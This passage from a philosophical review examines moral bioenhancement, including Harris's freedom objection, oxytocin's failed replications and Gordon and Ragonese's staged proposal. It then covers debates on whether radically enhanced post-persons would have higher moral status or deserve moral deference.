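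*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (Douglas 2011) replies with the case of James, a judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that feelings left over from his childhood incline him to give African-American defendants harsher sentences. A drug could reduce this bias. James has no false belief about the defendants to correct, and he already understands his bias.

Douglas cites psychological research suggesting that people can have an implicit racial bias without believing negative stereotypes, and brain-imaging studies that associate the two with different neural systems. Psychologists have since disagreed about how well tests of implicit bias predict behaviour. But Douglas also argues that an aversion can be treated directly even when a false belief caused it. Painkillers relieve pain without removing its cause, and people can lose a fear of spiders through gradual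 exposure, whatever they still believe about the spiders' venom.

Harris could answer that James has cognitive remedies too. James might compare his sentences with his colleagues', or ask a clerk to remove defendants' names and photographs from the papers he reads before sentencing. A more intelligent judge might think of these precautions sooner, but would still need to care enough about fairness to use them. James presumably does, since he is considering the drug.

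### Freedom between knowing and doing

Harris distinguishes being better at knowing the good, which he calls ethical expertise, from being better at being good. Between the two, he says, lies "a region entirely inhabited by freedom," and he never claimed that people who know what is good will do it. He takes the idea from Book III of *Paradise Lost*, where God tells his Son that man will have only himself to blame if he falls, because God made him "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris credits evolution with our sense of justice, but he keeps Milton's point about freedom. God could have made us unable to fall only by making us unfree, and there is no virtue in doing what one has to do. Harris fears that treatments aimed directly at our emotions could make wrongdoing impossible, whereas education gives us reasons not to do wrong and leaves the choice to us.

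He also concedes that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. He attributes some of this to weakness of will and some to our having many other things to do. For example, a doctor may sincerely intend to call an anxious patient but then spend the whole afternoon seeing other patients.

This concession limits how far Harris's argument supports the claim that greater minds would be morally better. Where people behave badly because they are mistaken, a better mind might behave better. But if only people's freedom determines whether they do the good they know, greater knowledge leaves them as free to do wrong as before, like Anselm's angels. Harris gives us reason to expect cognitive enhancement to improve people's judgement, but not to expect them to act on it more often.

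It is also odd to call everything between judgement and action freedom. The accountant who is too afraid to post her letter to the regulator is unlikely to say that her fear makes her free. If a drug calmed her, she could still decide not to post it. Douglas similarly argues that reducing a person's temptation to act against their own judgement makes them freer to act morally, and that it is hard to see how it makes them less free to act immorally. He contrasts this with an implanted craving to give money to charity, which might well restrict someone's freedom.

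He adds that people already change their own temptations without improving their beliefs. An unfaithful man might tell his friends that he will never again go to a certain bar, so that being seen there would embarrass him. Few people would object that he has given up a precious freedom to fall. Even where a treatment reduces freedom, the loss may be worth it, since most of us would stop a murderer without worrying much about his freedom to commit the murder.

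Persson and Savulescu try to show that moral bioenhancement wouldn't reduce freedom whatever freedom turns out to be:

- Suppose that we can be free even if earlier causes fully determine what we do. Then judicious moral bioenhancement simply makes it more common for our own view of what is good to determine our actions. We would be as free as the most virtuous people are now.
- Suppose instead that we are free only because nothing fully determines what we do. Then no treatment can fully determine it either, so our freedom limits how well the treatment works.

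The first half of the argument leaves out how a person came by their motives, which many philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism also think matters. A man whose employer secretly drugged his coffee to make him generous seems less free than one who chose the drug, even if the two now have identical feelings. The word "judicious" may exclude secret drugging, but then it needs an explanation. The second half leaves out the possibility that a powerful enough drug might remove the indeterminism that made the person free. Still, the argument does show that being reliably good needn't make anyone less free, which is enough to answer Harris's broadest complaint.

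Harris seems to mean two things by freedom. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) uses an example from *A Clockwork Orange* to separate freedom of choice from freedom of action. The violent Alex undergoes a treatment that makes him sick whenever he starts to form the intention to attack someone. He can still choose violence, but he can't carry it out. A different treatment might change his feelings so that he never chose violence. Pugh notes that the original treatment might not count as moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, because Alex could keep all his bad motives.

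Persson and Savulescu's own thought experiment goes further than either. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's mind and intervenes only when somebody is about to do something like murder, torture or rape, by changing that person's mind. They accept that nobody would then be free to commit such crimes. But they think a woman who decides for her own reasons not to kill someone would decide just as freely, and deserve just as much praise, as she would without the machine, because it never had to intervene. As Pugh interprets him, Harris thinks she would lose something, because her good decisions would no longer make a difference to whether anyone died. Persson and Savulescu do agree that the machine isn't moral enhancement, since it prevents terrible acts without improving anyone's motives.

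### Reason to decide and sympathy to act

Harris later moved closer to Socrates, in his opponents' view. In his book *How to Be Good* (2016), he considers someone who feels little sympathy for the world's poor. He says this person may need help with their feelings but has no moral problem, because they only have to know what is right and that they ought to do it. He compares overcoming weakness of will to "stiffening the sinews", a phrase from Shakespeare's *Henry V*. Persson and Savulescu reply that stiffening the sinews can only mean strengthening a person's motivation, which is what they wanted to do all along.

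Persson and Savulescu don't think sympathy can replace judgement, however. Their 2017 paper defines moral enhancement as strengthening someone's disposition to try, for its own sake, to do what they think they ought to do. Learning to swim doesn't count, even though it would help a person rescue others from drowning. Nor does the threat of punishment, because someone who behaves well to avoid prison hasn't become a better person. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and they rely on reason to direct both, because someone can be altruistic without knowing whether animals matter as much as people, or passionately want justice without knowing whether it means equality or giving people what they deserve.

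Douglas uses Heinrich Himmler to show what can happen when the judgement is wrong. Himmler believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews, so he would have regarded suppressing sympathy for them as a moral improvement. Douglas takes this as a reason to be cautious about changing emotions directly, but not as a reason never to do it.

Persson and Savulescu also expect better reasoning to lead people to conclude that morality demands more of them. They think most people find it much less wrong to let someone die than to kill, and that careful thought would undermine this belief. Suppose a woman is willing to give away up to £1,000 a year and thinks she owes £500, so she gives £500. Then she reads some moral philosophy, decides she owes £5,000, and gives £1,000. The gap between what she thinks she owes and what she gives has grown from nothing to £4,000, but she gives twice as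 much as before. A being with enhanced cognition might therefore fall further short of its own standards than we do of ours and still behave better than we do.

Greater mental powers might also make sympathy respond more to the number of people suffering. Persson and Savulescu observe that we can vividly imagine one person's suffering but not the suffering of a hundred people, so our sympathy hardly increases with the number. If this is because our imagination is weak, a being that could imagine the suffering of all hundred at once might feel far more sympathy than we do and be more strongly moved to help. This is one of the better reasons to think that a greater intellect could improve motivation as well as judgement. However, it applies only to a being that already feels sympathy, and a vivid imagination would also make a torturer more effective.

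### What oxytocin does

Persson and Savulescu think that altruism has a biological basis and that drugs could therefore strengthen it. Part of their evidence is that women are on average more altruistic than men. This evidence is weak, because differences in how parents and teachers treat girls and boys could also explain the gap. Their most promising candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that the body releases during touch and sex and that researchers can give as a nasal spray. It seemed to increase trust, sympathy and generosity.

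However, Persson and Savulescu report experiments in which people decided whether to sacrifice one person to save a group whose race they did not know. Those who had taken oxytocin were significantly more likely to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own. Oxytocin may therefore increase sympathy only for a person's own group. Persson and Savulescu conclude that anyone taking it would also need to reflect on why such group boundaries don't matter morally.

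The evidence that oxytocin makes people kinder to anyone has weakened since those experiments. Much of the early excitement came from a 2005 study by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, in which people who inhaled the hormone trusted strangers with more money. In 2015 Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough reviewed the attempts to repeat this result and found no reliable effect. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, tried again with 677 people and found no overall effect on trust. They didn't test whether oxytocin makes people favour their own group, so that finding might still be correct. But it came from the same kind of research, and relying on it without a large replication would be unwise.

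The finding, if correct, shows how a drug could strengthen a motive that most people admire and lead those who take it to treat outsiders worse. The best-known candidate for moral bioenhancement may do very little if the finding is wrong.

### Whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated

Everyone discussed so far assumes that cognitive enhancement can be distinguished from moral enhancement, but Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, think that Persson and Savulescu can't separate the two as cleanly as their argument requires. For Carter and Gordon, a cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which involves more than accumulating knowledge. They describe Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can barely hold a conversation or make an everyday decision. He knows more facts than most people, but they think he lacks wisdom.

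They then argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one. Nobody can live well without knowing how to, and most philosophers who write about wisdom hold that a wicked person can't be wise. So if we aim to improve someone's mind in the full sense, we already aim to make them morally better.

Carter and Gordon also argue in the other direction. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen emotions such as gratitude and justified anger. But on a view that Carter and Gordon take from Martha Nussbaum and others, emotions are, or at least contain, judgements. To be angry with a colleague is, roughly, to judge that he has wronged you. Improving people's anger would then involve improving their judgements about who has wronged whom, which is a cognitive task.

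The second argument is more useful because it explains how better thinking can change what people feel. A man who is furious because he thinks his neighbour stole his bicycle will usually calm down when he finds it in his own shed. But if emotions are judgements about what matters, correcting them may take more than information, since somebody who is indifferent to a stranger's pain may have every fact about it right.

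The first argument depends on using "cognitive enhancement" in a very demanding sense. A pill that doubled Derek's memory would count as cognitive enhancement in the usual sense, but it would make him no wiser. A terrorist who wants to modify a virus needs knowledge and concentration, but not wisdom. If we reserve the term for changes that bring wisdom, cognitive enhancement does make people better, but only because we have defined it that way, as Rakić did with the beings he wants to create. Carter and Gordon themselves agree that we should be careful about intellectual advances without moral ones.

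Their practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. They suggest asking what an enhancement would do, rather than whether it is cognitive or moral. This means asking whether it would encourage people to treat each other better or worse, and in what circumstances, and whether it would increase the risk that somebody builds or uses a destructive technology. A drug that improved concentration might encourage better treatment of others in a hospital but increase the risk from destructive technology in a weapons laboratory.

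### Enhancing the researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese return to Fenton's problem in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023). They argue that Persson and Savulescu's proposal leads to a "spinning wheel of delays", in which cognitive enhancement has to wait for moral enhancement, which has to wait for scientific advances that would come sooner with cognitive enhancement. They propose to break the circle in two stages. At first, only scientists working on moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancements, under regulation. Once these scientists had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could choose to take it, and only people who had taken it could also receive the cognitive enhancements.

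One of the scientists might be malicious. Gordon and Ragonese answer that people who want to destroy humanity are rare, that the chance of finding one in a small, carefully chosen group is negligible, and that psychological screening would reduce it further. A small group is less likely to contain such a person than the whole population is, but expertise and access matter more than numbers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the FBI's conclusion.

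Gordon and Ragonese admit that cognitive enhancements might also leak from the laboratory to the public. They think the risk is worth taking because the serious dangers we already face will continue unless someone develops moral enhancement. This is reasonable if moral enhancement is likely to work, but the record of oxytocin gives little reason for confidence. The first stage also has no time limit, so the researchers might spend decades with greatly improved minds without finding a remedy for malice.

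Their second stage would work best for people who already want to be good, or who want a better memory enough to accept better motives along with it. Someone planning a massacre would have good reason to refuse the moral enhancement and buy the cognitive one illegally.

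## Whether enhanced minds would have higher moral status, and whether we should defer to them

Persson, Savulescu and Harris debated how people would behave if their minds improved. Between 2009 and 2013, a partly overlapping group of philosophers asked what we would owe to people whose minds had improved far beyond the human range. If these people had a higher moral status than ours, they might sometimes be justified in killing us for their own benefit. The philosophers also asked whether we should defer to such people about who has higher moral status, since they might know better than we do.

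### Personhood as a threshold

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. A being with enough practical rationality counts as a person, and having more doesn't change its status. Agar quotes him as saying that increasing a person's rational powers would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

The threshold explains why we treat people as equals even though some reason much better than others. A surgeon who plans her week to the minute and a man who forgets most of his appointments can each make promises and answer for breaking them, so on Buchanan's view they have the same moral status. Beings who reasoned far better than the surgeon might be more admirable than we are, just as a saint is more admirable than a thief, but they would not have higher moral status.

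Buchanan also objects that nobody has described what a higher threshold would be like. He allows that this may be only a failure of imagination, but he won't accept that such a threshold exists until somebody describes it.

However, equal status might not bring equal rights. In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, Gray (2020) explains Buchanan's worry that enhanced people could develop forms of cooperation too demanding for the rest of us. He compares us to people who can play only Go Fish, a children's card game, and so can't contribute to a game of bridge. The enhanced might exclude us from much of public life, or make decisions for us as people now do for those with severe cognitive disabilities.

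### How many lives would justify killing one

Many philosophers call persons inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one to benefit others. If that rule is absolute, it is hard to see how a post-person could have any stronger protection. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, denies that it is absolute. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent the murder of a very large number. He adds that absolute rules make enormous questions depend on tiny differences. If torture were absolutely wrong, even the mildest torture would be impermissible when it was needed to prevent a catastrophe, but an act only slightly less bad for the victim might be permissible.

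If inviolability comes in degrees, some beings could have more of it than we do. McMahan imagines "supra-persons" whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also live longer and can be much happier. He supposes that we may kill one innocent person only to save about a thousand others from murder, and then suggests how supra-persons might change the numbers:

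| Who dies | Who survives as a result | Number of lives that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Persons | About 1,000 |
| One person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 900 or 950 |
| One supra-person | Persons | Perhaps 1,100 or 2,000 |

He claims only that such numbers are coherent and fairly plausible. But they may not reflect a difference in status, because his supra-persons would also lose more by dying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that death would deprive each of us of 40 good years and each supra-person of 45. Saving 900 supra-persons would then preserve 40,500 good years, and saving 1,000 of us would preserve 40,000, even if everyone had the same status. This explanation works less well for the last row of the table, since most people don't think that killing a man of seventy is less wrong than killing a man of thirty.

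McMahan also argues that if we regard supra-persons as our equals because differences in psychological capacity don't affect moral status, we need another explanation for why animals rank below us. He argues that species membership can't provide it, since most people who accept abortion don't give human fetuses the same protection as adults. Supra-persons might also differ from us enough to be another species, and it would be odd if whether they had higher status depended on how biologists classified them.

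### DeGrazia's post-persons

David DeGrazia, writing in 2012, thought he could supply the description Buchanan had asked for. In his story, set in 2145, careful genetic modification has produced a large population of people who typically speak ten to twelve languages and remember their early childhoods very clearly. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they regard it as a psychological disorder.

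DeGrazia describes enhanced people as impartial and strong-willed, without arguing that intelligence would make them so, because he wants to know what moral status they would have. His answer depends on which of two models of moral status is right.

On the respect-based model, persons have special protection because they can reason and hold one another to account, while people may sacrifice animals for a large enough benefit. DeGrazia claims that, on this model, post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. Accountability comes in degrees, and even a well-trained dog is accountable for a little of what it does, such as coming when called. If that isn't enough to make dogs our equals, our own unreliable efforts might not be enough to make us the equals of post-persons.

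Buchanan answered that even the most intelligent dog isn't accountable for reasons at all. A dog may stay off the sofa to avoid a scolding, but it can't defend its conduct or object that the rule is unfair. He also posed a dilemma for DeGrazia. If status rises with every increase in accountability, some humans already count for more than others. If it rises only at a second threshold, DeGrazia has to say where that threshold is. DeGrazia might fairly reply that nobody can say exactly where the first threshold is either. But we do know that only beings above the first one can answer for their actions. DeGrazia's post-persons have the same ability we do, only to a much greater degree. DeGrazia acknowledged in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), his reply to his commentators, that he had not convinced Buchanan.

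DeGrazia leans towards the interest-based model, which has no levels of status. On this model, all sentient beings count, and we may treat them differently only because their interests, capacities and circumstances differ. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four of them, the people may throw the dog overboard because it would lose less by dying than any of them would.

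This model may be less safe for us than it sounds. In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) points out that beings who lived for hundreds of centuries, or enjoyed pleasures we can't imagine, would have interests that we lack. If one of us were in the lifeboat with four of them, the reasoning for sacrificing the dog would also apply to the human, even though everyone aboard had the same status.

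### Weak thresholds and a status nobody can describe

Agar thinks personhood is a threshold but not necessarily the last one. He uses a distinction from *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas 2013) between strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement in the relevant capacities changes moral status, and weak thresholds, beyond which moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal and still belong in the same class, but a student who improves enough will move up.

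Human equality is consistent with both kinds of threshold, because the differences between people may all be moderate compared with what is possible. So the fact that we treat one another as equals doesn't show which kind of threshold personhood is. Stan Husi has since argued against strong thresholds. As Gray explains, Husi finds it implausible that removing some of a person's rationality could greatly lower their status if adding the same amount could never raise it.

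But this asymmetry is common. A plank has to reach across a stream to work as a bridge, and any length beyond that doesn't help anyone cross. Moral status could work the same way if it depends on being able to do something specific, such as answer for one's conduct.

Buchanan complains that nobody can describe a higher moral status. Agar replies that if the status depends on a cognitive capacity, beings without that capacity won't properly understand it. He compares this to understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of arithmetic. Someone who truly understands the theorem can reproduce the main steps of its proof. Similarly, if we truly understood the kind of practical reasoning that makes a being a post-person, we could do some of it, however badly, and would be post-persons ourselves. Agar (2013), in *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, makes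 the same point about mice, which would be persons if they truly understood why persons rank above them.

This seems to ask for too much understanding. Someone with no ear for music can know what perfect pitch is and why it helps a violinist, and Buchanan wanted only this sort of explanation. Still, there may be capacities we have no idea of. Schwitzgebel imagines an unknown property, Z, that is as far beyond us as understanding cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle. He thinks people who believe moral standing depends on several features have no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them. Someone who believes it depends on only one feature, such as practical reasoning, can deny that Z would matter.

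Agar concedes that our inability to describe higher moral statuses is just as compatible with their being impossible, so he needs a positive reason to believe in them.

### From three statuses to a fourth

His positive argument goes roughly like this:

1. Practical reasoning has no upper limit. Someone could in principle know English perfectly, because its speakers know only a finite amount of it, but there is always more mathematics to discover, and practical reasoning is like mathematics.
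2. Among the things we know, there are already three moral statuses. Rocks have zero status, sentient animals have more, and persons have more again.
3. So there is probably at least one further status somewhere in the unlimited range above us.
4. Beings with sufficiently superior minds would therefore probably recognise a status higher than personhood.
5. We should defer to their judgement, because they would know more of the relevant facts and reason better about them.

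Agar compares this with the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because it exists on Earth and the universe is vast. He thinks his own argument is stronger because it starts from three examples instead of one.

Rocks are a doubtful example, though. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller observed that a rock has no moral status because it can't think or feel, so nothing we do can hurt it. He regards talk of moral status as mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that we consider morally relevant. On that view, counting the statuses we already recognise doesn't show whether a new capacity would matter. He concluded that we don't have enough reason to expect even radically enhanced people to have a higher status than ours.

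The law has a similar series of categories, which ends at adulthood. In England, a child under ten can't commit a crime, an older child normally goes to a youth court, and someone who has turned eighteen goes to an adult court. Nobody would conclude from these three categories that a person who lived to 500 would probably reach a fourth. The law has them because children are still acquiring the maturity that responsibility requires, and it treats adults as having enough. Buchanan could likewise say that persons have enough practical reasoning to be accountable, and that the series of moral statuses ends there. To answer him, Agar would have to explain why practical reasoning beyond that level should matter to status.

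### Deferring to better moral judges

The last step bears most directly on whether greater minds judge better. Agar says it still seems absurd to him that 0.999... equals 1, but he believes it because people much better at mathematics tell him so. He thinks we should defer in the same way to cognitively superior beings about moral status, provided they are sincere. He cites Michael Smith's account of moral truth in support, since enhanced beings would be closer than we are to Smith's fully rational people.

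David Wasserman replied that this faith in moral expertise is extreme even for someone who believes in moral facts. Smith's examples, such as slavery, show only gradual agreement. In each, people came to see that those they had ranked below themselves were their equals. If greater minds continued in the same direction, they might be more likely to abolish the remaining ranks than to discover a new one for themselves. Wasserman also doubted that they would conclude in good faith that they ranked above us.

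Agar answered that we can learn about higher statuses only indirectly, by predicting what beings without our limitations would judge. But there is nobody to defer to yet. The mathematicians he trusts about 0.999... have published their proofs, but a student who guessed how mathematicians would settle an open problem, and then cited them as his authority, would be trusting his own guess. Until post-persons exist and tell us what they think, appealing to their judgement adds nothing to the argument from the three known statuses.

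Suppose enhanced minds existed and told us they had higher moral status than we do. In mathematics, a student can often check an expert's claim, such as the claim that 0.999... equals 1. If x is 0.999..., then 10x is 9.999..., and subtracting x from 10x gives 9x = 9, so x = 1. A careful mathematician would also explain why the rules of arithmetic apply to endless decimals, but anyone who knows school algebra can see that the claim isn't absurd.

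Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), asks why we are so much less willing to defer to others about morality than about other subjects. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates her puzzle with two men. Luc believes Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him, which seems sensible. John slaps a colleague at a seminar, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible. If there are moral facts for experts to know, it is puzzling that John's deference seems so much worse than Luc's.

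McGrath restricts the puzzle to "pure" cases, in which the adviser has no better knowledge of the facts and no better-functioning mind. A teacher who worries that he will mark a disruptive student too harshly can sensibly ask a less biased colleague what the essay deserves, but that case is not pure. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that pure moral deference seems suspicious because it means deferring to an equal. If so, Agar has some support, because a post-person would reason better than we do, and deferring to it might be no stranger than Luc's trust in the geographer.

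Before deferring to an enhanced mind, we would still have to know that its moral judgement was better, not just its reasoning about other things. McGrath argues that we have no independent check on this. We can check a weather forecaster's reliability by seeing whether it rains, but to check whether someone is right about a moral question we have to use moral judgements, usually our own. Michael Cholbi similarly argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, so a Kantian and a utilitarian might reasonably pick different experts.

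Imagine two enhanced advisers who agree with us on every moral question we are certain about, such as whether cruelty is wrong. Both have also pointed out inconsistencies in our views that we later recognised. One says that post-persons may use us in medical experiments, and the other says they may not. Their records are equally good, so we can't use them to decide which adviser to believe. Such a record would be a good reason to take an adviser seriously about promises or charity, but a much weaker reason to trust its view on whether it has higher moral status than we do. That is also the question on which the adviser has most to gain, and expertise doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

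### Supreme opportunities

Agar concludes that we should not risk creating post-persons. He stipulates that they "will treat mere persons exactly as they deserve", so that his objection doesn't depend on familiar stories about machines or mutants enslaving humanity. Because he assumes their good conduct rather than deriving it from their intelligence or status, his argument offers no evidence that such beings would behave well. But it does suggest that they could be very bad for us even if they behaved perfectly.

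He begins with what McMahan calls supreme emergencies, in which it may be right to sacrifice a few people to prevent a disaster. For example, a government might send workers to their deaths to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. He then adds "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. We don't think that researchers may kill people in experiments, however useful the results would be. Agar considers two explanations:

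- Persons have this protection because they are capable of practical reasoning. Post-persons would not take that capacity away from us, so we would keep the protection.
- Persons have it because nobody ranks above them. We would lose it as soon as post-persons existed.

He prefers the second explanation, because sacrificing lower beings for higher ones generally seems permissible. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might likewise be justified in experimenting on us, and we would be especially useful to them if we were similar enough to get the same illnesses. We could complain only about the earlier decision to create them.

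However, these examples support the first explanation just as well. Carrots and monkeys rank below those who benefit, but they also lack the practical reasoning that, on the first explanation, would protect them. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case in which beings capable of practical reasoning ranked below somebody else, and nobody has observed one.

Agar also expects that we would get little in return for our sacrifices. Monkeys contribute to research on Parkinson's disease, yet we would not give a monkey an expensive new treatment until every human patient had received it. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that people often mistreat animals, while Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. Agar should therefore have considered how animals would fare if people treated them only as morality allows.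 If morality requires us to compensate animals for the harm we do them, they might then be no worse off than they would be without us.

For example, suppose that post-persons killed one in every thousand of us for research, and that each victim lost 40 years of life. The average loss would be 0.04 years, or about two weeks. If the research gave everyone else an extra year, most of us would be better off than if post-persons had never existed. The victims would be worse off, and they might not think that other people's extra years compensated them.

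Even if we lost overall, creating post-persons might still be good on balance. Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, grants that post-persons are possible but objects that Agar counts only the effects on mere persons. Douglas makes a similar point by imagining a godlike observer who could add persons to a world that contains every other sentient animal. The persons would often have rich and fulfilling lives but would make life worse for the other animals, and it isn't obvious that the observer should refuse to add them.

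Agar can reply that nobody is obliged to create new beings with needs that are hard to meet. Many people think there is little moral reason to bring a happy person into existence, though there is strong reason not to harm people who already exist. On that view, giving priority to existing people wouldn't be a bias. But Douglas notes that existing people might become post-persons themselves, if they remained the same individuals after enhancement. Their gains would then include the stronger protection against sacrifice that everyone else had lost.

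### Whether they would treat us as we deserve

Sparrow thinks the most important question is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice our interests, not whether they would be justified in doing so. Like Fabiano, he argues from how people treat animals, and calls the abuse of animals grotesque. McMahan says people in the United States kill billions of animals a year for food, mostly after long periods of suffering, and get only trivially more pleasure from eating meat than they would from eating something else.

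Sparrow suspects that this mistreatment is partly how people mark themselves as superior. People put the interests of human babies before those of animals with a better claim to be persons, because in practice they care about who is human. They define "human" by contrast with "animal", and post-persons might define themselves by contrast with us in the same way.

They might also sincerely decide that we aren't persons. Humans use the standards of human life to judge whether someone can reason and answer for their actions, which is why we don't count young children as fully accountable even though they can give some reasons. Sparrow imagines beings who live for 100,000 years and see us as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason properly. Such beings could believe that all persons deserve respect, always act on that belief, and still do as they liked with us. Stronger moral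 motivation would not correct this error of judgement.

Those who expect greater minds to be morally better could answer that people mistreat animals because of poor judgement or weak will, which enhancement would correct. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, people who disapproved of eating meat did tend to eat less of it. We could also argue with post-persons about how they treat us, which animals can't do with us. And humans are a single species with evolved appetites, so our behaviour is a poor guide to how every higher being would behave. Sparrow therefore doesn't prove that post-persons would treat us badly. But our treatment of animals is the only example we have, and it doesn't support the idea that beings of higher status treat those below them well.

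Agar and Sparrow both argue from our treatment of animals, Agar to what post-persons would be allowed to do and Sparrow to what they would actually do. If our experiments on monkeys are wrong, they don't show that higher beings are permitted to sacrifice lower ones, but they do show that higher beings can behave badly. If the experiments are justified, we have less reason to expect post-persons to wrong us, but more reason to think that they could harm us without doing wrong.

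### Whether enhancement could lower a being's status, or ours

More recent writers have questioned whether status and mental power would rise together. Gray argues that radical enhancement would lower a being's status. He expects enhanced people to control their mental states directly, perhaps with light-sensitive proteins and optical fibres in the brain, adjusted from a device like a smartwatch. They could also dampen pain. This would make them much less vulnerable than we are, and he thinks moral status depends on vulnerability. On his view, if somebody had to be sacrificed, it might be right to choose the enhanced person before one of us.

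Yet a few people are born unable to feel pain, and killing one of them is surely no less wrong than killing anyone else. Vulnerability seems to affect what help people need more than how much they matter morally. After a road accident, for example, a doctor might reasonably give the last dose of morphine to someone in agony rather than to someone who could switch the pain off.

The technology Gray describes could more directly affect whether enhanced beings behave well. One of his examples is a teacher who selects a patient mood before working with children who have special needs. Someone who knew she ought to be patient could close the gap between her judgement and her motivation in this way. But she could also turn down her guilt after losing her temper, and whether she did so would depend on what she already cared about.

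In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2021) argues that followers of the respect-based model are committed to ranking post-persons above us. He assumes that full moral status is the highest there is and that it requires sophisticated cognitive capacities. Our capacities would be rudimentary compared with those of post-persons, so we would drop to partial status.

It is hard to see why the arrival of post-persons would change our moral status, since our capacities would stay the same. We could still make promises, give reasons and hold one another to account, which are the abilities Buchanan thinks matter. Terrill also defines post-persons as enhanced persons with a higher status than ours, so his argument can't establish that any amount of enhancement would produce one.

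His practical suggestion doesn't depend on this argument. He thinks the prospect of having less protection than post-persons gives us a reason to strengthen the moral protections of beings with lower status now, before we might be among them. That would be good for animals even if no one ever creates a post-person. It would help us only if post-persons followed the same rules, which they would need some motive to do.

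## The argument that higher moral status brings moral goodness

If post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice us, it matters a great deal whether they would want to. Rakić argues that post-persons of the right kind would probably spare us, and that if they did decide to kill us all, their decision would be morally better than our wish to stay alive. Crutchfield (2020) is more optimistic. In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, he expects post-persons to put our interests before their own, as the best people we know already do for others. Both arguments depend heavily on their definitions of a post-person.

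### A status that depends on the will

Rakić accuses Agar of bias for assuming that only a cognitive capacity could raise a being above persons. He thinks the will matters too, and that anyone can imagine a being without weakness of will. He sorts beings into three classes:

1. Sentient beings that are not persons can't reason about right and wrong.
2. Mere persons can reason about right and wrong, but sometimes fail to act on their reasoning.
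3. Post-persons can reason about right and wrong, and always act on their reasoning.

This answers Buchanan's complaint that nobody can describe a higher status. But a being that always followed its conscience might deserve more admiration without being owed more. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn*, compares personhood, as Buchanan understands it, to a driver's licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights. Even Terrill, who ranks post-persons above us, says that being a person doesn't depend on how well someone uses a person's capacities.

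Rakić replies that someone who knows what is right but is unwilling to do it is, on that occasion, incapable of moral action. But being unwilling is different from being unable. When he imagined himself taking the last seat on the bus, sitting down was a little shabby because he could have stood. Nobody would have minded him sitting if his legs had been about to give way.

Rakić's description of a post-person also fits some unlikely people. A night watchman might believe that he should be honest, do his job and look after his mother, and might have done all three every day of his adult life. If he reasons about right and wrong and always acts on his reasoning, he fits the description. Rakić presumably doesn't want to include him, since he defines mere persons as the humans who exist now. But the description covers only whether people live up to their moral beliefs, which is easier for people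 who have few of them. By this measure, the woman who read moral philosophy and doubled her donations moved further from being a post-person even though she was doing more good, because her standards rose faster than her conduct improved.

### Scruples and gratitude

Rakić gives two reasons to expect his post-persons to leave us alive, though he says they establish only a probability. One is that we already have scruples about beings of lower status. Most of us would be more reluctant to exterminate chimpanzees or dogs than cockroaches, and we approve more readily of medical experiments on rats than of killing animals for fur or ivory. He reasons that morally enhanced persons should have stronger scruples than mere persons do. He allows that they might still sacrifice some of us in an emergency or for a very large benefit.

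A pessimist could use the same examples. We have stronger scruples about chimpanzees than about cockroaches, perhaps because chimpanzees are more like us, so post-persons' scruples about us might depend on how far above us they were. They might feel quite close to us if they differed only in strength of will, but they might have much weaker scruples about us if their intellects exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed a cockroach's.

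A stronger will doesn't create new scruples. Many people think that experiments on rats are right when they could save human lives. If a researcher who believes this becomes more conscientious, she will come in at the weekend to finish the experiment rather than let the rats go.

Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, raise a more general problem. They are criticising Agar's argument from three known moral statuses to a fourth, but their objection also applies here. We can infer that the sun will rise tomorrow because we have seen it rise many times and tomorrow's sunrise is an event of the same kind. We can't infer much about a kind of thing that nobody has observed, unless it lies further along a scale we have observed. Rakić could say that his post-persons do lie on such a scale, because some people already act on their moral beliefs more reliably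 than others. He should then check whether those people treat animals better, but he offers no evidence on this.

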